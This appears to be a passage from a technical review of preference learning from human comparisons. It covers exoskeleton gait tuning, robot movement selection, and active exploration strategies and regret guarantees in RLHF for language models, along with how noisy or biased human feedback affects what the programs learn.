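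Liu and colleagues report a similar saving of about 15% compared with unassisted walking, but only two or three of their participants did those tests. A session with their program took about 21 minutes, including validation. It tuned six settings instead of four, so the times are not directly comparable, but they leave it unclear how much a learning program adds. One likely advantage is that it can change several settings together. Schäfer's participants changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, which can miss good combinations. The researchers suggest that some guidance would help people search more systematically.

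Walking also limits how many questions any program can ask. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used 12 comparisons, a number chosen after a pilot study to keep people from tiring or forgetting the options. Between comparisons, participants kept walking without assistance while they reported which option they preferred.

### Mapping what people like and dislike

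ROIAL's trial used the same exoskeleton as CoSpar's but had the other aim. Three non-disabled volunteers explored step length, step duration, and the sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis. These settings had 10, 7, 5 and 5 values respectively, giving 1,750 possible gaits. Each volunteer walked with 30 gaits for training and then 10 for validation, again without knowing when validation began. Li and colleagues compared the program's predicted label for each validation gait with the volunteer's own.

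Most predictions were correct or only one category off. This is encouraging because the program had tried less than 2% of the gaits, but the measure is lenient. There were four labels, from "very bad" to "good", and the researchers never tested a gait that the program predicted to be "very bad". A prediction of "neutral" was more than one category off only if the wearer answered "very bad". If a wearer had called every gait "neutral", every prediction would have been within one category. If a wearer had chosen labels at random, and the program had predicted "bad", "neutral" and "good" equally often, 67% of the predictions would still have been within one category.

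Li and colleagues reasonably left out those gaits to spare the wearers, but this meant the trial could not show whether the program had wrongly predicted that a wearer would find a pleasant gait intolerable. This matters for ROIAL in particular because it is meant to learn which gaits people can tolerate as well as how much they like them.

The resulting maps show that all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis tilt, both sideways and forwards, but disagreed about step length and step duration. A program that looks only for the best gait would learn little about this shared dislike, because it soon stops trying gaits that people dislike.

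Li and colleagues also estimated how much each setting influenced the program's predictions, by shuffling one setting's values at a time. For the two people who had used the exoskeleton before, sideways tilt and step duration mattered most. For the newcomer, forward tilt mattered most, scoring 0.45 against 0.23 for the next setting. Experience may change what people pay attention to, but with only one newcomer, the difference could just as well be personal. Li and colleagues warn that the labels were very noisy and that the order of the gaits may have biased them.

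Searching for the best gait can reveal some differences between people too. The step lengths LineCoSpar recommended for the six wearers ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the whole available range. To explain such differences, Tucker and colleagues fitted a formula for stable walking to the wearers' validation answers. They fitted it to five wearers at a time and tested it on the sixth. It predicted at least 62.5% of the answers for every wearer except one, for whom it predicted only 12.5%. A different formula, which favours keeping the body's weight directly above the point of pressure on the ground, predicted all of that person's answers.

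These validation answers compared the recommended gait with random ones, so this attempt to understand the wearers relied on gaits that the researchers had added for checking, not on the ones Thompson sampling had picked. Adding a few random gaits to a search may help researchers learn something about the rest of the range with little extra testing, although four per person is too few for a detailed map.

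A detailed map takes many more answers. In the study by Baek and colleagues, healthy adults tried 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. They rated how acceptable each setting would be for continued walking, and made 100 comparisons at each speed. Each person gave 303 ratings, about ten times as many as a volunteer gave during ROIAL's training phase. When a comparison contradicted the ratings, the participant repeated both until they agreed. This produces clean data for testing a model, but removes the contradictions that would occur in ordinary use.

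The volunteers in the exoskeleton trials above could all walk without the device, but Atalante, the exoskeleton used for CoSpar, LineCoSpar and ROIAL, is meant for people with paraplegia. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, and Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions about gait preferences require trials with them. Someone with little feeling in their legs may also judge a gait by different signs, such as balance or upper-body movement, and could answer more or less consistently than the volunteers. StageOpt's spinal stimulation trial involved only one patient.

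### Both aims with the same people

The robot study mentioned at the start comes from Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*. They compared three ways of choosing a small set of robot movements for a person to rank:

- The information-gain program picks movements whose ranking should reveal the most about the person's reward function.
- CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, draws movements at random from a bell-shaped distribution. After each ranking, it shifts the distribution towards the movements that the person ranked highly.
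- CMA-ES-IG, the hybrid, draws many movements from the same kind of distribution, sorts them into groups of similar ones, and shows the centre of each group. It does not calculate information gain, but the movements differ enough for people to tell them apart.

Dennler and colleagues explain why people may find the information-gain program frustrating. The program looks for movements that seem equally good under its current estimate, because it can't predict how the person will rank them. Suppose the estimate strongly indicates that someone wants a robot arm to hand over objects slowly. The program may then show three handovers that differ in height or angle but have the same medium speed. The answers improve the estimate, but the person keeps seeing handovers that are too fast and may conclude that the robot isn't learning.

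In simulation, 100 artificial users each ranked four options at a time for 30 rounds. The reward was a weighted sum of 4 to 32 features. All three programs estimated the weights from the rankings in the same way, so they differed only in the options they showed. The table gives averages over the 30 rounds. Accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is perfect, and regret is the simple regret of the option the program would recommend.

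| Program | Accuracy, 4 features | Regret, 4 features | Accuracy, 32 features | Regret, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| CMA-ES | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.5 |

With four features, information gain scored best on both accuracy and regret, although its lead over CMA-ES was not statistically significant. With 32 features, it scored worst on both. Dennler and colleagues note that evolutionary methods often do better when there are many features. Finding the most informative question also becomes slow, taking about six seconds per question compared with 0.005 seconds for the hybrid.

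The hybrid, however, showed users options with a higher average reward than either of the other programs did, whatever the number of features. With four features, the program that learned the weights most accurately therefore gave its users worse options while it was learning than the hybrid did. These measurements show the same conflict that the POLAR picture illustrates.

Dennler and colleagues repeated the test on four simulated robot tasks with four features each. Information gain again had the highest accuracy and the lowest regret on every task. They report that the hybrid's scores were always within 0.03 of the others', but in their averages for one task, choosing a robot's voice, the hybrid's accuracy was 0.80 and information gain's was 0.85.

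Fourteen people then taught two real robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that expressed happiness, sadness or anger through gestures. Each person used all three programs with both robots, without knowing the programs' names, and ranked three movements at a time. They rated how well the robot adapted to them and how easy it was to use, on scales from 0 to 8. For each robot they also ranked the programs, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

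| Program | Adapted to the person | Ease of use | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| CMA-ES | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

People ranked the hybrid significantly higher than both other methods. They also felt that it adapted to them better, and found it easier to use than CMA-ES. Its advantage in ease over information gain was not significant, which fits the earlier finding by Bıyık and colleagues that information gain produces easy questions. Information gain ranked last overall, but Dennler and colleagues don't report a test of whether it was less popular than CMA-ES.

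The participants rated what it was like to teach the robot. The study did not measure how accurately each program had learned a real person's preferences, so information gain could have been the least liked and still have learned the most. The participants were university students who only had to watch a movement or take an object from the arm. A poor gait in an exoskeleton is more unpleasant than a clumsy handover, so wearers might object to information gain more strongly.

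CMA-ES is also an imperfect stand-in for Thompson sampling. Both tend to pick options that are likely to be good, but CMA-ES often shows several similar options close to its current best estimate. Thompson sampling draws from the posterior, so while the posterior is still wide, the options can be far apart and easier to compare. Thompson sampling might therefore have scored better than CMA-ES for ease of use. The order could be different in a trial that gave CoSpar and ROIAL to the same wearers.

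## Which aim is pursued when language models are trained on human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. It first fits a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answer a person will prefer, and then adjusts the language model to give answers with higher predicted reward.

Often the program shows people two random answers from the language model rather than choosing its questions. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls this standard practice passive exploration. Programs that choose their questions mostly aim for a good language model at the end of training, with as few comparisons as possible. This is closer to low simple regret than to low cumulative regret, and whether it is the right aim depends on who has to read the poor answers produced during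 training.

### Who bears the regret?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish two situations. In the first, a company pays annotators to compare answers. A poor answer takes an annotator a minute to read, and the pay is the same as for a good one. The company wants to buy as few comparisons as possible, and the quality of the answers matters only if it affects the learning.

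In the second situation, a company learns from the people who use its product. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user came for help and does not get it if both answers are bad, so Liu and colleagues measure cumulative regret, averaging the shortfalls of the two answers. Weak regret, which counts only the better answer's shortfall, may describe some users more accurately. A user who gets a good answer and a bad one can use the good one, although they still have to read both.

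Liu and colleagues propose a version of Thompson sampling for each situation. Both versions pick the first answer in the usual way, but they differ in the second:

- With users, the program keeps drawing reward functions until a different answer comes out best.
- With annotators, the program looks for the answer whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. Each reward function in the posterior gives a probability that the person prefers the first answer, and the program picks the second answer for which this probability varies most.

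They also tested a third rule, which ignores reward and picks the most uncertain of all the pairs. To see how much the three rules differ, suppose the four gaits A to D are four answers to one prompt, and the first draw selects A.

| Rule | Pair | Average expected regret of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling for users | A with B (most often) | 0.35 |
| Thompson sampling for annotators | A with D | 1.8 |
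| Uncertainty only | C with D | 2.4 |

The third rule shows the person the two answers that are probably the worst. An annotator would hardly mind, but a user would.

### An ensemble in place of a posterior

All three rules need a posterior over reward functions. Nobody can compute an exact one for a reward model built on a large neural network, so these experiments use an ensemble instead. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and several small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward. The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' program, a penalty also keeps each head close to its starting weights so that the heads don't all become alike.

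After training, the heads' predictions tend to be similar for answers like those people have compared, and to vary more for unfamiliar ones. The program picks a head at random to approximate a draw from the posterior, and it measures uncertainty about a comparison by how much the heads' predictions vary.

This is a rough approximation, especially with few heads. Suppose an answer has a 1% chance of being the best, and each head independently ranks it first with that probability. With ten heads, there is a 90% chance that none ranks it first, in which case Thompson sampling would never select it until the heads changed. With 100 heads, that chance falls to 37%. The heads also share the language model underneath. If its list of numbers leaves out something that matters to people, such as a subtle factual error, no head can account for it, and the heads can agree closely on a wrong ranking.

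Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the disagreement between heads was informative. Their ensemble predicted single choices about as well as one ordinary network, but was much better at predicting two choices jointly. Joint predictions test whether a program accounts for which of its mistakes would occur together. For instance, if its estimate of how much people like bullet points is uncertain, its joint predictions should reflect that it is likely to be wrong about several answers with bullet points or about none of them.

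### Two tests from 2024

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with an information-seeking rule. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate answers, and the program picked two of them for comparison. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the person. The program trained only its reward model, which used an ensemble of ten heads, and left Gemini Nano unchanged. In the final test, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each new prompt, and the program returned the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers measured how often the simulated person preferred this answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

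The information-seeking rule, "infomax", picked the pair whose predicted choice varied most across the ensemble. The other rule was called double Thompson sampling, although it is simpler than Wu and Liu's algorithm of that name for preference matrices. It drew two heads from the ensemble and took the best answer under each, redrawing if the answers were the same.

Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept refining its estimates of answers that the data had already shown to be poor. Those estimates had little value in this test, because the system returned only its top-ranked answer. After 30,000 comparisons, passive exploration reached a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

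In their experiments, Liu and colleagues also trained the language model. It summarised Reddit posts, and a larger reward model judged up to 50,000 comparisons between summaries. For each post, the current language model wrote 20 summaries, and the program used an ensemble of 20 heads to choose two for the judge to compare. The language model then learned from the judge's choice by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

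The researchers ran all three rules with a one-billion-parameter model. They scored each rule on the quality of the summaries shown to the judge during learning and on the quality of the latest model's summaries of new posts.

| Rule | Summaries shown during learning | Latest model on new posts |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling for users | Best | Worst |
| Thompson sampling for annotators | Middle | Best |
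| Uncertainty only | Worst | Middle |

This is the clearest demonstration of the conflict in language-model training, because the researchers ran the same system under every rule and reported both scores. They show the results as curves averaged over three runs and do not state the size of the differences. The rule that served users best trained the least successful model, and the best rule for annotators used both reward and information.

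Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the version for users learned more slowly. It showed two answers of similarly high quality, so the judge's choice revealed less. DPO also makes smaller changes to the language model when the two answers are alike. The second reason concerns the training method, so it would not apply to an exoskeleton.

The two tests disagree about whether pure information-seeking beats double Thompson sampling. One likely explanation is that the systems used the comparisons differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues' system only had to recognise the best of 100 answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' language model learned directly from the compared pairs, including what to avoid.

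The full program with the annotators' rule reached the same quality as passive exploration with two to five times fewer comparisons. Better questions explain only part of this reduction. After the first 1,000 comparisons, randomly chosen heads, not the judge, labelled about 30% of the training pairs, which gave the language model extra training data without more comparisons from the judge. When the researchers tested the parts separately, active selection of pairs helped on its own, and the extra labels helped further. The program also did best when the chatbot GPT-4o-mini replaced the judge and made the answers less predictable.

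### Matching 200,000 comparisons with 20,000

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, return to the information-seeking rule with a larger system. Several of them had worked on the 2024 study at Google DeepMind. Their language model was a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters, and they trained it on 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. Each round goes as follows:

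1. The program takes 64 new prompts, and the current language model writes 16 answers to each.
2. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For every pair, each of 100 heads predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first answer. The program selects the pair for which this prediction varies most.
3. A simulated person chooses between the two answers.
4. The program updates the reward model and its heads, then the language model, and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

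In one example, the task was to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since a preference between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The variance can be used in place of information gain and takes less computation. The two questions used earlier to show how to estimate information gain from four sampled reward functions have variances of 0.093 and 0.003, which rank them in the same order as their gains of 0.29 and 0.01 bits. Two identical answers have a variance of zero, so the rule avoids the useless questions that volume removal can favour. Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed exploration, but unlike information-directed sampling, it chooses pairs without taking regret into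 account.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model did as well as one trained offline on 200,000. The offline method first collects all its comparisons from the original language model's answers, then fits the reward model, then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues measured success by win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated person prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's.

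They also predict that the new method would match a billion offline comparisons with one million, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation. For each method, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. The larger b is, the faster the win rate approaches 100%. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. With a ratio of 1.8 and the same starting point, the gain at one million would be about 230-fold. The training set had 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data. The tenfold gain is a measured result in simulation, but the thousandfold figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

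The simulated person was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback, so its preferences were too complicated for the learning program to represent exactly. However, it turned rewards into choices with the logistic link, which the program also assumed, and it also judged the final test. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many human comparisons the method would save.

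### How much comes from better questions?

The tenfold gain combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues ran four methods, which differ in how soon the language model learns from the comparisons and in how the program picks a pair:

| Method | When the language model changes | Pair shown |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the comparisons | Random answers from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 comparisons | Random answers from the latest model |
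| Online | After every 64 comparisons | Two of 16 answers, at random |
| Information-directed | After every 64 comparisons | The most uncertain pair of the 16 |

The gap between the last two methods shows the benefit of asking better questions. The comparison is fair in most respects, since both methods sample 16 answers per prompt and update equally often. The information-directed method uses a larger head for its main reward estimate, but the researchers found that a larger head didn't help the other methods. The information-directed method did best, but its advantage over the online method is shown only as a gap between two curves, with no number given, so the whole tenfold gain can't be credited to information gain.

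With frequent updates, models trained by earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The basic training signal for an answer is its predicted probability of beating the other answer, minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2, which makes the language model more likely to write it, and the other answer gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to both signals. If the nudge were 0.01, the signals would be +0.21 and −0.19. With the nudge, the model kept improving without the slower learning rate that had previously delayed the collapse. All of this would work just as well with questions chosen at random.

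Asghari and colleagues select pairs with the same information-seeking rule that did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, and they didn't test double Thompson sampling again. Their result therefore shows that the rule beats random questions in the new system, but not that it beats double Thompson sampling.

The rule may suit the new system better for several reasons. In 2024 the candidates always came from the same language model, so infomax could keep selecting queries about the same kinds of poor answers. Now the language model improves during training and writes fewer of them. The new system also trains the language model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, so the reward model has to score both poor and good answers accurately. The larger ensemble, with 100 heads instead of ten, should also give better estimates of uncertainty. Only a test with both rules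 in the same system could show which of these changes matters. *AERO* (2026), a more recent method for online RLHF, also uses disagreement within an ensemble.

### Plausible answers instead of a region of interest

None of these programs has a region of interest like ROIAL's. They don't need one to avoid gibberish, because every candidate comes from a language model that already writes sensible text. Even a rule that selects queries only for information is limited to answers the model might plausibly give. When the candidates come from the current model, as in the systems of Liu et al. and Asghari et al., they also tend to improve during training.

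This limit differs from ROIAL's because a plausible answer is not necessarily tolerable. If the language model sometimes writes insulting or dangerous answers, the program may select them, and may favour them while the heads' estimates of how bad they are differ. This may be acceptable when the answers are shown to annotators, but a company that learns from its users would need a separate filter or a rule like ROIAL's.

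The other difference is that the program can easily miss excellent answers that the language model rarely writes. If the model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 15% with 16 candidates and 63% with 100. At 0.1%, the chances are 1.6% and 10%. ROIAL draws its candidates from the whole range of gaits, so its choice doesn't depend on what the exoskeleton already tends to do.

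### Choosing questions without a separate reward model

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose questions without an ensemble or a separate reward model. In DPO the language model itself implies a reward, which is higher for an answer that it has become more likely to write since training began. Lin and colleagues calculate the gradient of this reward for each answer, meaning how much the reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If g is the difference between the gradients for two answers, the pair's score is

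√( gᵀ V⁻¹ g )

Here V is a matrix that sums up the gradient differences for all the pairs selected so far. A pair scores well if its answers differ in a way that earlier pairs did not. Suppose ten earlier pairs differed only in length and one only in tone, each with a gradient difference of size 1. A new pair that differs in length then scores 0.32, and one that differs in tone scores 1.

This is close to the aim of information gain, since the score measures how much the program has left to learn and ignores how good the answers are. The program applies the score to prompts as well as answers, so it can leave out prompts that would add little information. Asghari and colleagues take their prompts in a fixed random order and suggest prompt selection as future work.

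A full gradient has as many entries as the language model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues calculate the gradient only for a small set of added parameters and compress the result to a fixed length, such as 8,192 numbers. They then rescale every gradient to the same size. Longer answers usually have smaller gradients, so without rescaling, the program would tend to select short answers for its queries.

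Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO outperformed existing selection methods across several language models and real preference datasets. Their theory concerns very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that it extends to the transformers used as language models. Asghari and colleagues found that training without a separate reward model was not competitive in their own system, but this result covers only the versions they tried, and they did not compare them directly with ActiveDPO.

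### A regret guarantee for Thompson sampling

The experiments don't guarantee that any rule keeps regret low in general. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves such a guarantee for a version of Thompson sampling that learns from comparisons of whole sequences of moves. "Function approximation" means that the program chooses from a class of functions, such as those a neural network can represent, instead of estimating each situation separately, so it can apply what it learns to new situations.

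Their program draws a function that predicts the total future reward after each move. This is simpler than Dueling Posterior Sampling, which draws a reward function and a model of the moves' effects, then plans with both. Over T rounds, regret grows at most about as fast as √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the length of the sequences and the complexity of the function class. This regret counts the shortfalls of both sequences, so it would suit a system that learns from its users.

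The proof assumes that the class contains the true function, and that updating a function in the class by looking one move further ahead gives another function in the class. It also assumes that the slope of the link function is always at least 1/κ, and the bound grows with κ. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the logistic link, but this can't be right, because the logistic curve's slope is never more than 1/4. For rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5. For sequences whose total rewards can differ by 10, it is about 22,000, the same large constant that appears in Wu and Sun's bound. The guarantee is therefore most useful for single answers with a narrow range of rewards. The proof also assumes draws from the exact posterior, which an ensemble only approximates.

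### Optimistic methods that waste comparisons

Feng and Fu's regret concerns reward alone, but RLHF usually maximises

expected reward − β · KL( new model, reference model )

The reference model is the language model as it was before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The best model under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

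(its probability under the reference model) · exp( reward / β )

A small β lets the new model concentrate on the answers with the highest rewards, and a large β keeps it close to the reference model.

According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many recent methods explore by adding a bonus to a DPO-style objective. These bonuses are often based on optimism, as in UCB, where the program acts as if uncertain answers were as good as the evidence allows. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimism can fail badly when the program compares the wrong pairs.

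Their first example has three answers. Answer 0 has a reward of 1, answers 1 and 2 have rewards of 0, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. VPO, an optimistic method, measures rewards relative to a fixed baseline that mostly gives answer 0 in this example. In each round, VPO draws both of the answers to be compared from its current model.

Suppose the first comparison uses only answers 1 and 2, possibly the same one twice. The program still has no evidence about how either compares with answer 0, so optimism leads it to treat both as much better. It therefore draws only from answers 1 and 2 again, which provides no evidence about answer 0 either. If rewards can be at most 1 and β is 0.1, the program's chance of drawing answer 0 falls below 1 in 22,000. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the program loses at least half a point in every round from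 the second to about the 11,000th.

The obvious remedy, drawing one answer from the current model and the other from the reference model, can waste comparisons too, as Li and Yan's second example shows. They interpret two other methods, XPO and SELM, as drawing answers this way. In the example, the reference model nearly always gives an answer with a reward of 0, while two rarer answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Either of these beats the usual answer more than 99.9% of the time, so comparisons with the usual answer hardly help the program to tell them apart. Comparing the two directly would favour the better one 88% of the time. The proven loss is much smaller here, at least 0.01 per round, with a probability of at least 1 in 64, for a number of rounds that depends on how rare the two good answers are.

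Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model, much as Wu and Sun do. They also measure optimism relative to the latest model, so the baseline improves along with the program. Their regret grows in proportion to

T^( (β + 1) / (β + 2) )

The new bound grows as √T when β is 0 and as T^(2/3) when β is 1. Earlier guarantees were proportional to √T for any β, but their constants grow exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by β. The other factors in the new bound grow only polynomially with the number of answers and the largest reward, assuming the reference model doesn't strongly favour answers people dislike. Li and Yan conjecture that the exponential constants can't be removed without a slower rate.

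The proof covers one fixed list of answers and does not account for different prompts. Part of the bound is proportional to the square of the number of answers, and a language model can write an enormous number of them, so we can learn little from it about the regret of a real chatbot. The examples are more useful because they show which pairs to avoid.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a program does not need optimism or Thompson sampling. In each round, the program fits the reward function that best explains the comparisons so far and calculates the best language model for that function and the chosen β. It then gets a comparison of one answer from this model with one from the reference model. Its regret grows only in proportion to log T.

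This seems to contradict the example from the tutorial on Thompson sampling, in which a greedy program never found out whether action 3 was better. The difference is the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(reward/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, every answer satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ new probability / reference probability ≤ exp(1/β)

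With β = 1, the program gives every answer at least 37% of its probability under the reference model, even answers it currently rates poorly. It therefore keeps producing answers that the reference model might write, and can correct its mistakes without deliberately exploring.

The KL penalty also reduces the loss caused by errors in the estimated rewards. In an ordinary bandit, a tiny error can make the program switch entirely to the wrong action, but under the penalty it only shifts the probabilities a little, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. If the error after t comparisons is 1/√t, the squared errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 10, while the errors themselves add up to about 200. This is why regret over T rounds can grow with log T instead of √T.

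The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the strength of the penalty, because the regret bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Li and Yan report that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, worked best with β between about 0.01 and 0.02. Even at 0.02, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the guarantee far too weak to show that a real system can skip exploration. The guarantee is also compatible with Li and Yan's second example, because it allows a very long run of uninformative comparisons with the reference model.

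Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six possible actions and β = 1. Greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as the optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret. The simulations support the theory where the penalty is strong, but they don't cover the small values of β that companies are likely to use.

The regret in this theorem also leaves out the second answer in each comparison. That answer always comes from the reference model, even after the program has learned to write much better ones. This does little harm when annotators read the answers, but if users made the comparisons, they would keep receiving answers from a model that the company already knows how to improve.

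## What happens when the person's answers do not fit the model?

Thompson sampling and information gain both rely on a posterior that assumes the person's rewards stay fixed and their answers contain a known amount of noise. Many simulations meet these assumptions because researchers generate the answers from the program's own model. Real people may answer more carelessly than the program assumes, favour whichever option came last, or change their minds. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues noted that the accuracy of their model of the person limits how well information gain can choose questions.

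### Ten answers from a careless wearer

Suppose two gaits differ in reward by 1, and the program only has to learn which is better. Its noise parameter is set to c = 0.5, which implies that the wearer will pick the better gait 88% of the time. In fact the wearer's noise is 2, so they pick it 62% of the time.

Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen gait by e^(1/c). If one gait wins six of ten comparisons, four wins cancel the four losses, and the other two wins set the odds at e^(2/c) to 1. These odds are 55 to 1 with the assumed noise and 2.7 to 1 with the true noise.

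| Score after ten comparisons | Probability that the winner is better, assuming c = 0.5 | The same, with the true c = 2 | How often the worse gait wins by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 98% | 73% | 9% |
| 7–3 | 99.97% | 88% | 3% |
| 8–2 | over 99.99% | 95% | 0.7% |

In about 13% of such sessions, the worse gait wins most of the ten comparisons, and the program then gives it a probability of at least 98%.

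Overestimating the noise does less harm. If the program assumes a noise of 2 and the wearer's is really 0.5, the better gait typically wins 9–1. The program then gives a 98% probability that the winner is the better gait, when with the correct noise it would give practically 100%. The worse gait wins a majority in fewer than one session in 2,000.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain why this asymmetry holds more generally. If a person never makes mistakes, their true reward function fits the answers as well as any other, whatever noise the program assumes. If they make a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as 1/c rises. In simulated grid worlds, assuming too little noise caused much more regret than assuming too much. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise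 assuming more noise when in doubt.

### Estimating the noise

A program can also measure the noise in a person's answers. Ghosal and colleagues gave each simulated person four known reward functions and asked for five pieces of feedback on each. They chose the noise level that best explained the feedback, then used it to learn an unknown reward function from five more answers. This worked nearly as well as knowing the true noise level.

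In a repeat of the test, seven people gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to handle. Fitting the noise level improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program chose which kind of feedback to request, because a wrong noise level affects both which question is chosen and how the answer is interpreted.

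That is some evidence for fitting the noise, though not much. The method also needs a reward function that the researchers already know, and they don't know in advance which gaits an exoskeleton wearer will find comfortable. To check the model, they could instead ask the same question twice. In the two-gait example, the program predicts that the second answer will contradict the first 21% of the time, but this wearer's does so 47% of the time. Baek and colleagues had participants redo contradictory answers until they agreed, which removes the data this check needs.

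Repeated answers are also limited, because they show only the difference in reward divided by the noise. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) therefore compare several people, or "teachers", who share the same rewards, in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. If one teacher picks the better of two options 73% of the time and another 88%, the logarithms of their odds are 1 and 2, so the first is twice as noisy. Over 100 simulations with two teachers whose true reliabilities were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. Freedman and colleagues call this accurate. The typical error is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell a careful teacher from a careless one but too large to measure either precisely.

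Knowing who is careless helps a program decide whom to ask. In another simulation, a program recommended conferences to a student or asked one of three professors which type of paper was more relevant. One professor answered at random, one almost at random and one almost perfectly. Over 20 problems with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, a program that chose its professor earned more reward and learned the relevance scores more accurately than one assigned a professor at random. A professor who makes occasional mistakes can be more informative than the most accurate one, because the mistakes show how close two options are.

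Language-model training usually ignores such differences. Freedman and colleagues point to three well-known projects that treated all feedback as coming from one person, although their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses comparisons to estimate how attentive different users are. In simulation, its method separated attentive users from casual ones even when it assumed the wrong kind of distribution.

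Letting people answer "about equal" reduces the noise in their answers. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues used, with c = 1 and a threshold of 1, a person comparing options that differ by 1 picks the better one 50% of the time, says "about equal" 38% of the time and picks the worse one 12% of the time. Without the extra answer, they would pick the worse one 27% of the time. The simulated users made fewer mistakes with this option, but they followed the program's model exactly. Real people's thresholds vary, so an appendix to the paper shows how to learn the threshold and the noise along with the rewards.

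### Mistakes that do not average out

More answers eventually correct the careless wearer's result, because the better gait still wins more often. A systematic bias is harder to correct. Suppose A is better than B by 0.3, the noise is 1, and the wearer gives whichever gait came second a bonus of 0.5. When B follows A, B wins 55% of the time, so more comparisons in that order would still favour the wrong gait. When A follows B, A wins 69% of the time. Using both orders equally often brings A's overall win rate to 57%, almost exactly what it would be with an unbiased wearer.

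Li and colleagues suspected an order effect of this kind in ROIAL's trial, and proposed a separate study to measure the noise in wearers' labels. In simulations, they tested only random noise. The program learned more slowly when they tripled the noise in both labels and comparisons. Swapping the order is easy, but the exoskeleton studies described here don't test whether it improves the learned rewards.

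A cycle is another pattern that the model cannot fit at any noise level. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The program then predicts 50% for every pair, as if the person were undecided, even though the pattern is stable. Double Thompson Sampling avoids this by using a preference matrix, but it needs many more comparisons.

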